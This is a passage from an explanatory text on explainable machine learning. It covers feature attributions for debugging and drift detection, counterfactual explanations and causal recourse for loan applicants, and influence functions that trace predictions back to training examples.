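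A developer can make this choice without noticing. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values, then approximated them by assuming that features are independent, which gives interventional values. KernelSHAP resets absent features by default. TreeSHAP, as first described, estimates conditional values by default from how the training data pass through the trees, and offers resetting as an option. The two tools can therefore give different attributions for the same model even when both work correctly. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ only in how they fill in absent features.

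### A debugging session

To find out why the model makes mistakes, a developer at the bank might start with past borrowers who repaid even though the model scores them above 35%, and compute an attribution for each. Many of these attributions resemble the refused applicant's, with 30 points for late payments and 20 for debt. The developer shows them to an experienced loan officer, who agrees that both features matter but thinks a score of 60% is much too high for such borrowers.

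The attribution alone does not show whether the points come from each feature separately or from their combination. A model in which late payments always added 30 points and debt always added 20 would produce the same two numbers. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) extended SHAP to separate the effect of each feature on its own from the effects of interactions between pairs of features. For the loan, this separates out the 20 points that arise only from the combination, which the developer can then investigate.

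The developer checks the records and finds that the combination is rare and comes mostly from one branch in one bad year. They hypothesize that the model learned the extra 20 points from those few borrowers. To test this, they remove that branch's records, retrain the model and score the same people again. If the estimate for borrowers with both problems drops to about 40%, the removed records were responsible. The developer still has to check the new model on borrowers from other branches or later years, because a lower estimate is not necessarily more accurate. If the estimate stays at 60%, the hypothesis was wrong, even if it seemed plausible given the attribution.

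Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages in an online discussion group about atheism from messages in one about Christianity. It was right on 94% of held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

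To check whether this mattered, they collected 819 web pages on each subject from elsewhere. The classifier was only 57.3% accurate on these pages. A version trained without many of the suspect words was 69.0% accurate on them, although it did worse than the original on the held-out messages (88.6%). A developer who relied on accuracy on the held-out messages would therefore have chosen the model that did worse on the web pages.

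They then asked crowd workers with no training in machine learning to clean up the original classifier. Each worker saw ten explained messages and marked words the classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. After three rounds, which took about eleven minutes in total, the classifiers did considerably better on the web pages. They improved more when the researchers chose messages whose explanations covered many important words than when the messages were random. No group worked without explanations, though, so a plain list of the classifier's most heavily weighted words might have worked as well. The researchers also knew beforehand that the data had this fault, and it is harder to tell whether attributions reveal such spurious correlations when nobody knows what to look for.

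This example also shows why a developer should look at some correct outputs. If a classifier gets the right answer from a message header, the developer has no error to investigate until the headers change.

Attributions can help developers find faults in a model's code as well as in its data. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a biological target. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions even though they were bonded to different neighbours. This led the researchers to examine the network's design, and they found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about their bonds.

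### Two organisations

Bhatt and colleagues describe two organisations that used attributions in this way. Organisation A helps financial institutions explain their credit models, most of which use tabular data. The institution's data scientists first train a model to the accuracy they want, and its risk analysts stress-test it. Before launch, the analysts also review Shapley values to confirm that the model uses the features a human would use for the same task.

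This review can catch a model that relies on something absurd. It is less useful for judging a model that has found a real pattern the analysts don't know about, because the pattern will also look like a mistake to them. A model can also use all the expected features but give them the wrong weights.

Organisation A preferred Shapley values to LIME because LIME's explanations were often unexpected and did not match human intuition. Bhatt and colleagues connect this to LIME's sensitivity to its sampling, and that sensitivity is a good reason to distrust LIME. The mismatch with intuition is a weaker reason, because a developer looking for faults needs a method that can give surprising explanations when the model behaves surprisingly.

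The organisation presents each feature's contribution as a percentage of the total, with its direction. The refused applicant's attribution would become 60% late payments and 40% debt. Percentages are easy to read, but they don't show how much the features changed the estimate. Contributions of 3 points and 2 points would also give 60% and 40%.

Organisation B analyses video of people driving. Its engineers used heatmaps, which colour each part of an image by its attribution, to check a model that detects smiles. They expected the heatmaps to highlight the driver's mouth. On very small datasets, they could work out which situations led the model to detect smiles that weren't there, and whether correct detections came from the right part of the face. They also found that a model meant to detect raised cheeks focused on the mouth. People usually raise their cheeks when they smile, so the mouth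 had predicted raised cheeks well enough in training.

The method stopped being useful at scale. An engineer can follow the heatmaps through one video but not through 100 million frames. Averaging the heatmaps does not help, because a given pixel may show a mouth in one frame and a seat belt in the next. An average is easier to interpret for a table of loans, where the debt column means debt for every applicant. The organisation considered grouping the heatmaps automatically, but people would still have had to label what each group showed.

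One of its solutions was to simplify the final step. To detect drowsiness, it trained separate complex models to recognise signs such as closed eyes and yawns, then combined their outputs in a simple model. An engineer can see which sign led to an alert without a heatmap, although the models that recognise the signs remain opaque.

### Checking for leakage and drift

Data leakage occurs when the training data contain information that will not be available, or will not mean the same thing, once the model is in use. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis. A model can use the ID number to predict the diagnosis and do very well on held-out records from the same source. A developer is unlikely to spot the problem by reading outputs, but will notice if the ID number keeps appearing at the top of the attributions. This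 check takes little effort or expertise, because a developer doesn't need to know much medicine to see that an ID number shouldn't predict illness. Leakage is much harder to spot when the feature is plausible, such as a test that doctors order only after they suspect the disease.

To detect drift after release, Lundberg and colleagues proposed attributing the model's error, as well as its output, to its features. For example, two borrowers with late payments and high debt both have a predicted default risk of 60%, but one repays and the other defaults. Their ordinary attributions are the same, with late payments adding 30 percentage points to the reference output of 10% and debt adding 20. For the borrower who repaid, the squared error rises from 0.01 at the reference output to 0.36. Shapley values divide this increase into 0.20 for late payments and 0.15 for debt, so both features made the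 estimate worse. For the borrower who defaulted, the squared error falls from 0.81 to 0.16, and the values are −0.40 and −0.25 because both features improved the estimate. By averaging these values over recent borrowers, a developer can see whether a feature still reduces the model's error.

Lundberg and colleagues used feature attributions to monitor the errors of a model that predicts how long a hospital procedure will take. They trained it on one year of hospital records and simulated its use over the next three. Partway through, they deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The swap was not visible in the model's overall error, but the error attributed to one of the rooms jumped when it happened. They also found two problems they had not introduced. A temporary fault in the records system had corrupted some entries about general anaesthesia, and a feature for atrial fibrillation,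 a heart rhythm disorder, had gradually gone from reducing the error to increasing it as technology and staffing changed. This is unusually good evidence that attributions can find real faults, although it comes from a single hospital dataset and from the developers of the method.

The approach requires knowing the true outcome. A hospital learns how long an operation took on the same day, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. In the meantime, a developer can monitor the feature attributions for the model's outputs and hope they change when something goes wrong.

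Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, found that feature rankings often do not change when a model performs worse. They trained tree-based models on several datasets, added random noise to the test data and compared the average TreeSHAP rankings before and after. On one synthetic dataset, a model's accuracy score fell by about ten points on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, but its five highest-ranked features stayed in the same order.

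They also altered the age and race columns in the Broward County data on reoffending. Among people who did not reoffend, the share the model wrongly flagged rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the other. Age was not among the top five features before or after the change, so someone watching the ranking would not have known that it had been altered.

Some of their other results are less worrying than they look. On a survey of household spending, adding one kind of noise barely changed the rankings, but it barely changed the model's accuracy either. Attributions should stay stable if the model still works equally well. Zafar and colleagues recommend combining several signals and raising an alarm if any one of them changes. In their main comparison, this raised an alarm every time, including when accuracy hardly changed, and they acknowledge that they did not test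 for false alarms. Their evidence is stronger for using attributions alongside other drift checks than for their particular combination.

### From single cases to a ranking

The rankings in these drift tests are based on averages of many local attributions. Developers like them because reading thousands of separate explanations would take too long. Organisation A planned to produce such rankings for its risk analysts. The SHAP software makes them easy to produce. It averages the absolute values of each feature's attributions over the training data, then sorts the features by that average.

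Features with very different effects can have the same average attribution. If one feature moves every applicant's score by 1 point and another moves the score of one applicant in fifty by 50 points, both average 1 point. The second feature could decide whether that applicant gets a loan.

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten model builders who had experience with explanation tools. All ten used these average rankings somewhere in their work, though some knew that averaging hides features that matter rarely but strongly. The researchers then proposed three additional rankings. The first ranks features by range, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest attributions, which draws attention to extreme cases. The second ignores the top and bottom 5% of attributions before measuring that gap, so it picks out features that matter for a sizeable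 group. The third counts the people for whom a feature is among the three most important.

They tried these on a model that uses US census data to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by the usual average, with a score of 0.73, while hours worked per week scored 0.43. But capital gains were among the top three features for 20% of people, compared with 34% for hours worked. Capital losses ranked eighth by the average and second by range, because a few people in the data had extremely large losses. A developer might want to check whether those entries were real.

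Seven of the ten people returned for a second interview. Each looked at either the census model or a model of mortality risk, first with the usual ranking and then with all four rankings. Five said they would look for features whose position changed between rankings, either to understand the model or to start debugging it. One person using the mortality model noticed patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible in a living person, so the values were probably missing or entered wrongly.

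Participants also became less sure that they understood the models. Okeson and colleagues count this as a success because the usual ranking had led people to describe a model confidently in terms of three to five features. That is reasonable, but the study did not measure whether the new descriptions were more accurate. Everyone saw the usual ranking first, so some of what they found later may have come from spending longer with the model. Participants also worried about the time it would take to compare four rankings in their own work, and one said that time-pressed people in industry might skip the extra ones.

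## Can a counterfactual tell a person what to change?

Feature attributions can help a developer look for faults, but they are a poor guide for someone who wants a different decision. In the loan example, late payments have a Shapley value of 30 points and high debt has 20, but the applicant can still change only the debt.

An attribution also leaves out the bank's cut-off. It divides up only the model's estimate, but the decision depends on the cut-off too. The attribution is 30 and 20 in every row of this table, but the changes that would get the applicant a loan differ from row to row.

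| Bank refuses above | No late payments (20%) | No high debt (30%) | Neither problem (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | grant | grant | grant |
| 25% | grant | refuse | grant |
| 15% | refuse | refuse | grant |

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, describe an applicant who learns that income and loan amount mattered most. From the weights alone, the applicant cannot tell whether changing one input would be enough, whether both would have to change, or whether even that would fail. The researchers define a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs that flips the decision when changed and contains nothing unnecessary. With a cut-off of 35%, late payments and debt each form such a set, but at 15% the only such set contains both, so the bank would still refuse an applicant who cleared only the debt.

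### How the search works

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions to people who know nothing about the model's internal workings. The method looks for the input c that is closest to the real input x and gets a different decision:

minimise d(x, c) subject to f(c) ≠ f(x)

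Here f returns the decision, and d measures the distance between two inputs. If the model returns a score instead, the developer can choose a target score y′ and minimise

λ(f(c) − y′)² + d(x, c)

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving far from the real input. The developer solves this repeatedly, raising λ until the score is close enough to y′. Software that trains neural networks can also do this search. In training, it adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit the data, but here it keeps those numbers fixed and changes the input.

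The counterfactual depends heavily on the distance measure, d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their undergraduate grades, admission test scores and race. They then searched for changes that would give each student an average predicted grade. With plain squared distance, the search set race, which the data code as 0 or 1, to values such as 0.3 and −0.4. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, one student's counterfactual had an undergraduate grade average of −1.6 and another's had 8.4. Grades span a much narrower range than test scores, so even an absurd change in grades added little to the distance.

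They recommended a different distance:

d(x, c) = Σ |xₖ − cₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which measures how far people's values typically lie from the median. Dividing by it puts grades and test scores on a comparable scale. Adding absolute changes, rather than squared ones, favours counterfactuals that alter only a few features. This property, called sparsity, makes them easier to read. With this distance, the students' grades did not change and their test scores moved to between 32 and 36.

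For the two Black students, the search also changed their race to white. This change is useless as advice, but it is good evidence that the model's predictions depended on race. However, Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that the model ignores race.

Later methods add constraints to the search. A plausibility constraint keeps c close to the kinds of people who appear in the training data, and other constraints stop the search from lowering someone's age or changing their race. Some methods return several different counterfactuals so that the person can choose. One is DiCE (short for "diverse counterfactual explanations"), which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan published in 2019.

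In the loan example, clearing the debt and removing the late payments each change one yes-or-no feature, so they tie on the number of changes. If the bank marks late payments as fixed, clearing the debt is the only option left. This improves the advice, but the applicant might never learn that late payments counted more. Marking race as fixed would have hidden the most troubling fact about the law school model. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that focusing on features people can change may lead them to believe they controlled an outcome when they did not. Someone deciding whether to contest a refusal needs to know about the fixed features too.

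### Counterfactuals as a test of the model

Searching for a counterfactual is mathematically almost the same as searching for an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that makes a model give the wrong output. In an image, the smallest change that flips the label is usually spread over many pixels and barely visible. Such a change would make a poor explanation, but developers can use its size to measure how easily someone could fool the model.

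Bhatt and colleagues describe three organisations that do this. Organisation D detects adult and violent content in images uploaded to public platforms. Its quality-assurance team repeatedly nudges the pixels of a test image in the direction that most increases the model's error, until the image evades detection. The team averages the size of the change over a random sample of images and uses the result to compare candidate models. A larger average means that an attacker has to alter an image more. But the result depends on the search method, and an attacker with a better one might evade detection with a smaller change.

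Organisation E has a model that labels forum posts as positive or negative. Its engineers use gradients to rank the words in a post by their effect on the label, then change the highest-ranked words until the label flips. This ranking is an attribution, and it helps the engineers find a counterfactual by narrowing down which words to try. They also apply the method to posts the model got wrong, to find the smallest edit that would produce the correct label.

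Organisation C, which hopes to help Medicare applicants correct their forms, uses the same algorithm to find corrections and to test its models. Its engineers average the distances between applications and their counterfactuals to get a robustness score for each model. The algorithm works on any model and produces several counterfactuals per run, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them is the closest to the original application. To avoid impossible suggestions, it uses the training data to guide its search, and domain experts can add constraints.

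Counterfactuals are unusually well suited to correcting errors on a form. If an applicant has entered the wrong income, fixing it changes only that entry. Wachter and colleagues treat features as independent partly because people can use counterfactuals to check their records for errors that matter. The applicant still has to recognise which entry is wrong.

### When one change causes another

A change in one part of a person's life often causes changes in others, unlike a correction to a form. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a lender that approves a loan if salary plus five times savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches only $200,000.

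| | Salary | Savings | Salary + 5 × savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $75,000 | $25,000 | $200,000 |
| Only salary changes | $100,000 | $25,000 | $225,000 |
| Only savings change | $75,000 | $30,000 | $225,000 |
| Salary changes and savings follow | $85,000 | $28,000 | $225,000 |

A search that treats the features as independent finds the two middle options. But suppose that people like this applicant save 30% of their salary. Each extra dollar of salary then adds 30 cents to savings, which the lender counts five times, so the total rises by $2.50. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough to make up the missing $25,000. This result is further from the applicant's current position than the savings-only option because both features change, but the applicant only has to act on salary. By the researchers' measure, this takes about half as much effort as saving another $5,000 directly.

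In this case, ignoring causes makes the advice too demanding, but it can also make the advice fail. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a lender that considers both income and time in the current job. Suppose the lender adds income in thousands of dollars to four times the years in the job, and requires a score of 80. Someone who earns $50,000 and has been in the job for five years scores 70. The counterfactual is an income of $60,000. If they get that income by changing employers, their years in the job fall to zero and their score drops to 60. If they stay for two more years and get a $2,000 raise, they reach 80.

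Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the action that requires the least effort instead of the nearest input. They use a structural causal model, a set of equations that describe how each feature depends on others and on unobserved circumstances. They infer the applicant's circumstances from their current features, apply the proposed action, and calculate how the other features would change. In the savings example, 30% of the current salary is $22,500, so the applicant must have another $2,500 from elsewhere. Keeping that $2,500 fixed and raising the salary to $85,000 gives savings of $28,000.

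This approach also improves on a list of fixed features. People can't change their race or directly set their credit score, but their credit score can change when their salary or savings do. A method that treats the credit score as fixed would miss this, and one that treats it as freely adjustable would give advice that nobody could follow. One of Wachter and colleagues' examples has this weakness. It gives the diabetes risk score a patient would have if their insulin level were 154.3, but doesn't suggest how to reach that level.

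Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on German credit records. For a 32-year-old man with a loan of $1,938, the search that ignored causes recommended waiting six years. Their method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less. Across 50 people, the actions from the search that ignored causes took on average 39% more effort, by the researchers' formula, with one kind of lending model and 65% more with another. The researchers chose that formula themselves and estimated the causal equations by fitting straight lines to the same data, so these percentages do not measure how much effort real borrowers would save.

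### What anyone can promise without a causal model

The obvious objection is that lenders seldom know the true causal model. Karimi and colleagues accept this, but reply that methods without a causal model also make causal assumptions. Such methods assume either that changing one feature leaves the others unchanged or that people can keep the others fixed without effort. The reply is sound, because advice about actions requires some view of their effects, but the causal equations remain just as hard to find.

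*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proved that more data would not solve the problem. If the features a person changes affect other features, in general only the true equations relating the features can guarantee that the advice will work. Even a randomised experiment could establish only how a raise affects savings across a population, not what one applicant would have saved, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the raise.

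A bank can run its current model on any altered input and report the exact decision. It can guarantee that decision to a person who makes the change if the model stays the same and the altered feature affects nothing else the model uses. Otherwise, the bank can only offer advice that will probably work.

The researchers developed two ways of giving such advice from a causal diagram, which shows which features affect which but not by how much. The first uses many sets of equations that could describe these effects, and selects an action that works under most of them. The second estimates an action's average effect on people who match the person receiving the advice on every feature that the action does not change.

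They tested the methods on simulated loan applicants with seven features. When the lender used a simple linear model, advice based on a single, wrongly specified set of linear causal equations worked for only 19% of people. Advice from the two new approaches worked for 93% to 100%, though it required larger changes on average. The gap was much smaller with other lending models, where advice based on the linear equations worked for 80% or 94% of people. All the methods started from the correct causal diagram, and the simulation had no hidden common causes, so real lenders should expect worse results.

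### Passing the test without changing the outcome

Following a counterfactual's advice can improve a person's score without improving the outcome that the score predicts. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, imagine a hospital that decides whom to let in by predicting from symptoms whether visitors have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may get in but is still just as infectious. A causal model of the features alone would not rule out advice to take cough drops, because they do reduce coughing. The causal model also has to include the infection.

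The same thing can happen with loans. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) mentions applicants who open dummy credit card accounts to raise their credit scores, which does not improve their ability to repay. If these applicants default, the lender loses money, and the applicants may also be worse off, with a debt they cannot pay.

König and colleagues propose recommending only actions that improve the real outcome, such as vaccination in the hospital example. Stopping the model from using features that people can manipulate, such as coughing, would make it less accurate, because coughing is a useful sign of infection. In tests on simulated and partly simulated data, their method led to better outcomes and better decisions when the causal knowledge was correct. The method requires more causal knowledge than the salary example does, because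 the bank must know what causes default as well as how the features affect each other. König and colleagues also accept that gaming the model may be justified when its task is morally questionable.

### When the model changes first

A bank may replace its model while a person is still acting on its advice. Barocas and colleagues note that lenders routinely retrain credit models because the economy changes or because borrowers behave differently, perhaps in response to the lenders' own explanations. In the loan example, clearing the debt brings the estimate to 30%, only 5 points below the cut-off. A retrained model could easily put the same person at 36%, above the cut-off. Researchers working on robust recourse look for advice that would still work after small changes to the model.

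According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues argued that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise. If the applicant makes the recommended change, the lender should grant the loan even if its model has since changed. This would protect someone who has spent a year paying off debt. König and colleagues object that if following the advice does not make the applicant more likely to repay, the promise commits the lender to a decision it knows is mistaken. But without a promise, the applicant carries all the risk. A promise that expires and covers only actions that plausibly reduce the chance of default would address much of this objection.

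Avasarala and colleagues study what happens when advice and retraining affect each other repeatedly. A lender releases a model and recommends actions, applicants follow the recommendations, and the lender retrains the model on the results. If the advice was to open dummy accounts, the number of accounts then predicts repayment less well, and the new model gives it less weight. The next applicants therefore need different advice. The researchers look for a stable model, one that would not change if the lender retrained it on the behaviour it had prompted. They prove that repeated retraining approaches such a model as long as people's responses to the advice are weak enough. In their experiments on credit data, models that accounted for causal effects gave people less incentive to game them.

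The proof covers lenders that score people with a weighted sum of features and know how those features affect each other and the outcome. It also uses the same formula for everyone to measure how hard a change is to make. Under these assumptions, the calculation recommends the same change to every applicant. The work is therefore more useful to a lender setting a general policy than to an individual who wants to know what to do.

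### What the bank does not know about the applicant

Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind this kind of explanation:

- Changing a feature corresponds to a clear action in the real world.
- The training data are enough to put different features on a common scale.
- The features matter only for the decision in question.
- The model is stable, responds to each feature in a consistent direction, and has only two outcomes.

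The job change breaks the first of these, and retraining breaks the last.

The common scale is a problem because distance in the data doesn't measure effort. A year of employment might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's records and $10,000 in another's. Neither figure reflects how hard it would be for a particular applicant to earn more, which might take a single conversation for one person and be impossible for another.

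The features a lender considers also affect other parts of a person's life. A lender might advise someone to stay in their job when they need to leave it for better health insurance. A lender that knew about the person's health, family and plans could give more suitable advice, but collecting that information would invade their privacy. Barocas and colleagues see this as a paradox, because the explanation is supposed to give the person more control over their own life. Offering several counterfactuals partly avoids the problem, because the applicant can choose among them without telling the lender why.

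A model may also respond inconsistently to a feature. It might favour people who have spent two to four years in a job but not those who have spent five, so an applicant could follow the advice for too long and lose the benefit. Lenders also set interest rates as well as granting or refusing loans. An applicant might follow advice that leads to an expensive loan without learning that different changes would have led to a cheaper one. Because the lender chooses which outcome to explain, it could choose the one that is most profitable for it.

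Researchers have rarely asked people which counterfactuals they would prefer. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot with 20 crowd workers, which tested whether the usual mathematical measures match people's preferences, and a two-day study in which 41 people considered realistic credit applications. The paper uses the results to propose a two-stage account of how people choose, based on how acceptable a change is and on a weighted measure of distance. People are unlikely to follow advice they find unacceptable, so their preferences are worth measuring. But the participants were responding to scenarios, so the study cannot show whether people would make the changes or get loans as a result. To find out, researchers would have to follow refused applicants until they applied again.

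### Reading attributions as causes

Many organisations in Bhatt and colleagues' study wanted causal explanations, and one chief scientist called finding causal factors "the holy grail of explainability". This demand may lead people to read causes into explanations that describe only the model.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) looked for this mistake in 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. In 42.5% of them, the authors treated the explanations as evidence about the real world and not just about the model. The figure was 16.1% for the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% for the rest. People and a language model each classified the papers, and the researchers then resolved the disagreements.

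It is easy to mistake a statement about the model, such as "late payments raised this model's estimate," for a statement about borrowers, such as "late payments make people default." Wang and colleagues give examples of papers that used SHAP to infer which smartphone features customers prefer or what makes hotel guests satisfied. The hotel paper also recommended actions to managers. These papers were written by researchers, who ought to be more careful than most readers. Wang and colleagues' count covers any claim about how features relate to real outcomes, including claims of mere association, not only causal ones.

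Such claims might do little harm if attributions usually matched the real relationships. Wang and colleagues tested this with 81 simulated datasets, for which they knew how each feature affected the outcome. They trained an accurate model on each and checked whether SHAP and LIME recovered the direction of each feature's effect and the features' order of importance. The explanations often looked right on average, but some were badly wrong even when the model predicted well. The main data characteristic behind the errors was correlation between features. When features are correlated, a model can use one in place of another without losing accuracy, such as credit cards in place of debt in the bank's records.

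They suggest training several equally accurate models and comparing the attributions. If the attributions differ, they may not reflect the real relationships. Similar attributions are more reassuring, but something missing from the data could still cause both the feature and the outcome, as when a job loss leads to both late payments and default.

Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should use attributions to propose hypotheses and then test those hypotheses by other means. For example, a bank that suspects that late payments cause defaults could send payment reminders to a random half of its borrowers. If the reminders reduced late payments but not defaults, the bank would have good reason to doubt its hypothesis.

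## How do developers trace a prediction back to training examples?

In the loan example, the developer who suspected one branch's records removed them and retrained the model. Leave-one-out retraining does the same with each training example in turn, measuring how much the prediction changes when the model is retrained without it. This is the most direct way to measure an example's effect, but a bank with 100,000 past borrowers would have to train 100,000 models. Developers therefore usually estimate these effects from a single trained model.

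To see what developers are estimating, suppose an insurer has records of ten drivers. Nine claimed 100 last year and one claimed 1,100. The insurer's model predicts the mean, 200, for every customer.

| Driver removed | New prediction | Actual change | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| the one who claimed 1,100 | 100 | −100 | −90 |
| any one who claimed 100 | 211.1 | +11.1 | +10 |

### From retraining to a formula

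The last column comes from an influence function, a technique that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning. The method calculates how the model would change if one example counted very slightly more in training, rather than removing the example. Each of n examples normally has a weight of 1/n, so removing one changes its weight by −1/n. The method estimates the effect of removal by extending the effect of the tiny change in a straight line to −1/n.

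Let θ stand for the model's internal numbers and L for its loss, a measure of its error on one example. The influence of a training example z on the loss at a test point is

−∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient at the training point, ∇L(z), describes how strongly and in which direction z pushes the model's internal numbers. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average loss on all the training data curves as those numbers move. Its inverse converts the push into a movement, which is small in directions where the average loss curves sharply. The gradient at the test point then converts the movement into a change in the test loss. The formula has a minus sign because training moves the numbers in the direction that reduces the loss.

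The insurer's model has only one internal number, the prediction of 200. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient at each training driver is the prediction minus that driver's claim, which is −900 for the outlier and 100 for everyone else. The Hessian is 1. Increasing the outlier's weight raises the prediction at a rate of 900 per unit of weight, so reducing that weight by 1/10 lowers the prediction by 90. Reducing any other driver's weight by the same amount raises it by 10. The actual changes are slightly larger because removing a driver also reduces the total weight of the training data, which this linear estimate doesn't account for.

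The estimate can be much less accurate for the loss than for the prediction. If a new customer later claims 100, the loss on the prediction of 200 is 5,000. Removing the outlier would reduce the loss to zero, but the formula estimates a reduction of 9,000, which is impossible. The formula still ranks the outlier first, and developers mostly use the scores for ranking.

Koh and Liang checked their estimates against the results of retraining. The two matched closely for a simple classifier of handwritten digits, and their correlation was 0.86 for a small neural network with about 2,600 parameters. A large model's Hessian is too big to invert, so they approximated the part of the formula they needed. Even this approximation takes considerable time and memory.

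### An insurer that got outliers

In Bhatt and colleagues' study, Organisation F, which explains risk models in the insurance industry, tried to use influence functions to find the past drivers who had most influenced a customer's predicted risk. It hoped to show the customer how it priced similar drivers. The calculation took too long to be practical. When the organisation did let it run, many of the influential drivers were outliers who affected every customer's prediction but weren't similar to any of the customers.

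The mean-claim model has the same problem. The driver who claimed 1,100 is the most influential for every customer, by a factor of nine. A realistic model would give different customers different predictions, so its rankings could differ too. But an extreme driver usually has a large gradient, which increases the size of that driver's score for every customer. Koh and Liang show that in a common type of classifier, examples have more influence if the model fits them badly. Examples with unusual features that few others share also have more influence, because little in the rest of the data counteracts them. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the most influential images for vision models are often outliers too.

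Organisation F wanted to find drivers who resembled the customer. The formula worked as intended, but influence functions identify drivers whose removal from the training data would change the prediction. A customer might be interested to learn that one stranger's accident had doubled their premium, but this would not tell them how the insurer treats people like them.

One remedy is to scale every gradient to the same length, so that only its direction counts. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) does this to stop outliers from dominating. For a customer who claims 100, each of the nine ordinary drivers would then score 1 and the outlier would score −1. The insurer could find similar drivers this way, but the scores would no longer estimate the effect of removing a driver. Scaling can also introduce distortions. When the paper applied it to text, it gave extra weight to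 very short sentences that happened to mention the right name.

### Why outliers help a developer

A developer looking for bad data wants to see the outlier first, because the 1,100 might be a typing error for 110, or it might come from a lorry in a dataset of family cars.

Koh and Liang tested this on 4,147 emails labelled as spam or not spam. They switched the labels of a random 10% and simulated a person checking the emails one by one and correcting any wrong label. The person started with the emails whose loss was estimated to rise most if they were left out of training. A mislabelled email tends to rank high because the other emails contradict its label, so a model trained without it would predict a different label. Checking in this order repaired the data faster than checking at random or starting with the emails that had the highest loss. The second comparison matters more because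 sorting by loss takes much less computation.

In their other test, the researchers trained a model on data from about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and three of those had returned. The researchers removed 20 of the children who had not returned, leaving three returns out of four, and the model then misclassified many children in the test data. The cause was hard to identify from the model's coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had larger ones than the feature marking a child. But when the researchers picked a misclassified child and computed how much each training example influenced the prediction, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as anyone else.

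Here the influential examples were unusual and resembled the case being explained, which made the fault easy to recognise. The researchers had planted both faults, so they knew what to look for. A developer without that knowledge would still have to work out what four influential patients had in common.

Developers can also use influence to detect when a model depends too heavily on a few examples. Koh and Liang used it to make invisible changes to a model's training images, which were 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. For each of the 591 test images the model had classified correctly, they tried to cause a misclassification. Altering one training image worked for 57% of the test images, and altering ten worked for all but one.

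### Cheaper ways to rank examples

TracIn, introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020), avoids the Hessian by following the training process. It credits each training example with the changes in test loss that occur when training uses it. Suppose the insurer's prediction starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards each claim it processes. A first claim of 1,100 raises the prediction to 110. For a customer who claims 100, the loss falls from 5,000 to 50, so the outlier has helped. If the same claim comes up again when the prediction is 200, it rises to 290 and the loss increases from 5,000 to 18,050. TracIn adds up these effects, whereas leave-one-out retraining compares only the finished models.

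This exact version assumes that the model trains on one example at a time, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic because it would be far too slow. In practice, developers save a few copies of the model during training and compare the gradients of the training and test examples for each copy.

*TRAK* (2023) introduced a method that compresses the gradients with a random projection, which mixes millions of numbers into a much shorter list while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. Comparing the short lists and correcting for the rest of the data then takes a manageable amount of computation.

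A similarity search looks for the training examples most like the test input, without considering how the model was trained. Organisation F could have used one to find comparable drivers. But the examples it finds may not be the ones that shaped the prediction. In Koh and Liang's experiments, some of the training images that most helped a neural network recognise a particular fish were pictures of dogs. Other training images made a prediction worse even though they had the same label as the test image.

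### Do the estimates match retraining?

The influence formula assumes that training has found the single best set of parameters, and that the loss function curves upward in every direction from that point. Neural networks usually violate both assumptions.

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with retraining for networks of different sizes. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 if both methods put the training examples in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. On handwritten digits, for the test image with the highest loss, the correlation was 0.87 for a small network and 0.22 for a 50-layer one. In a tiny network that classified flowers, it was 0.97 with weight decay, which discourages large parameter values, and 0.51 without it. The results also varied widely between test images, so a developer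 who checked the method on one prediction could not assume it would work on another.

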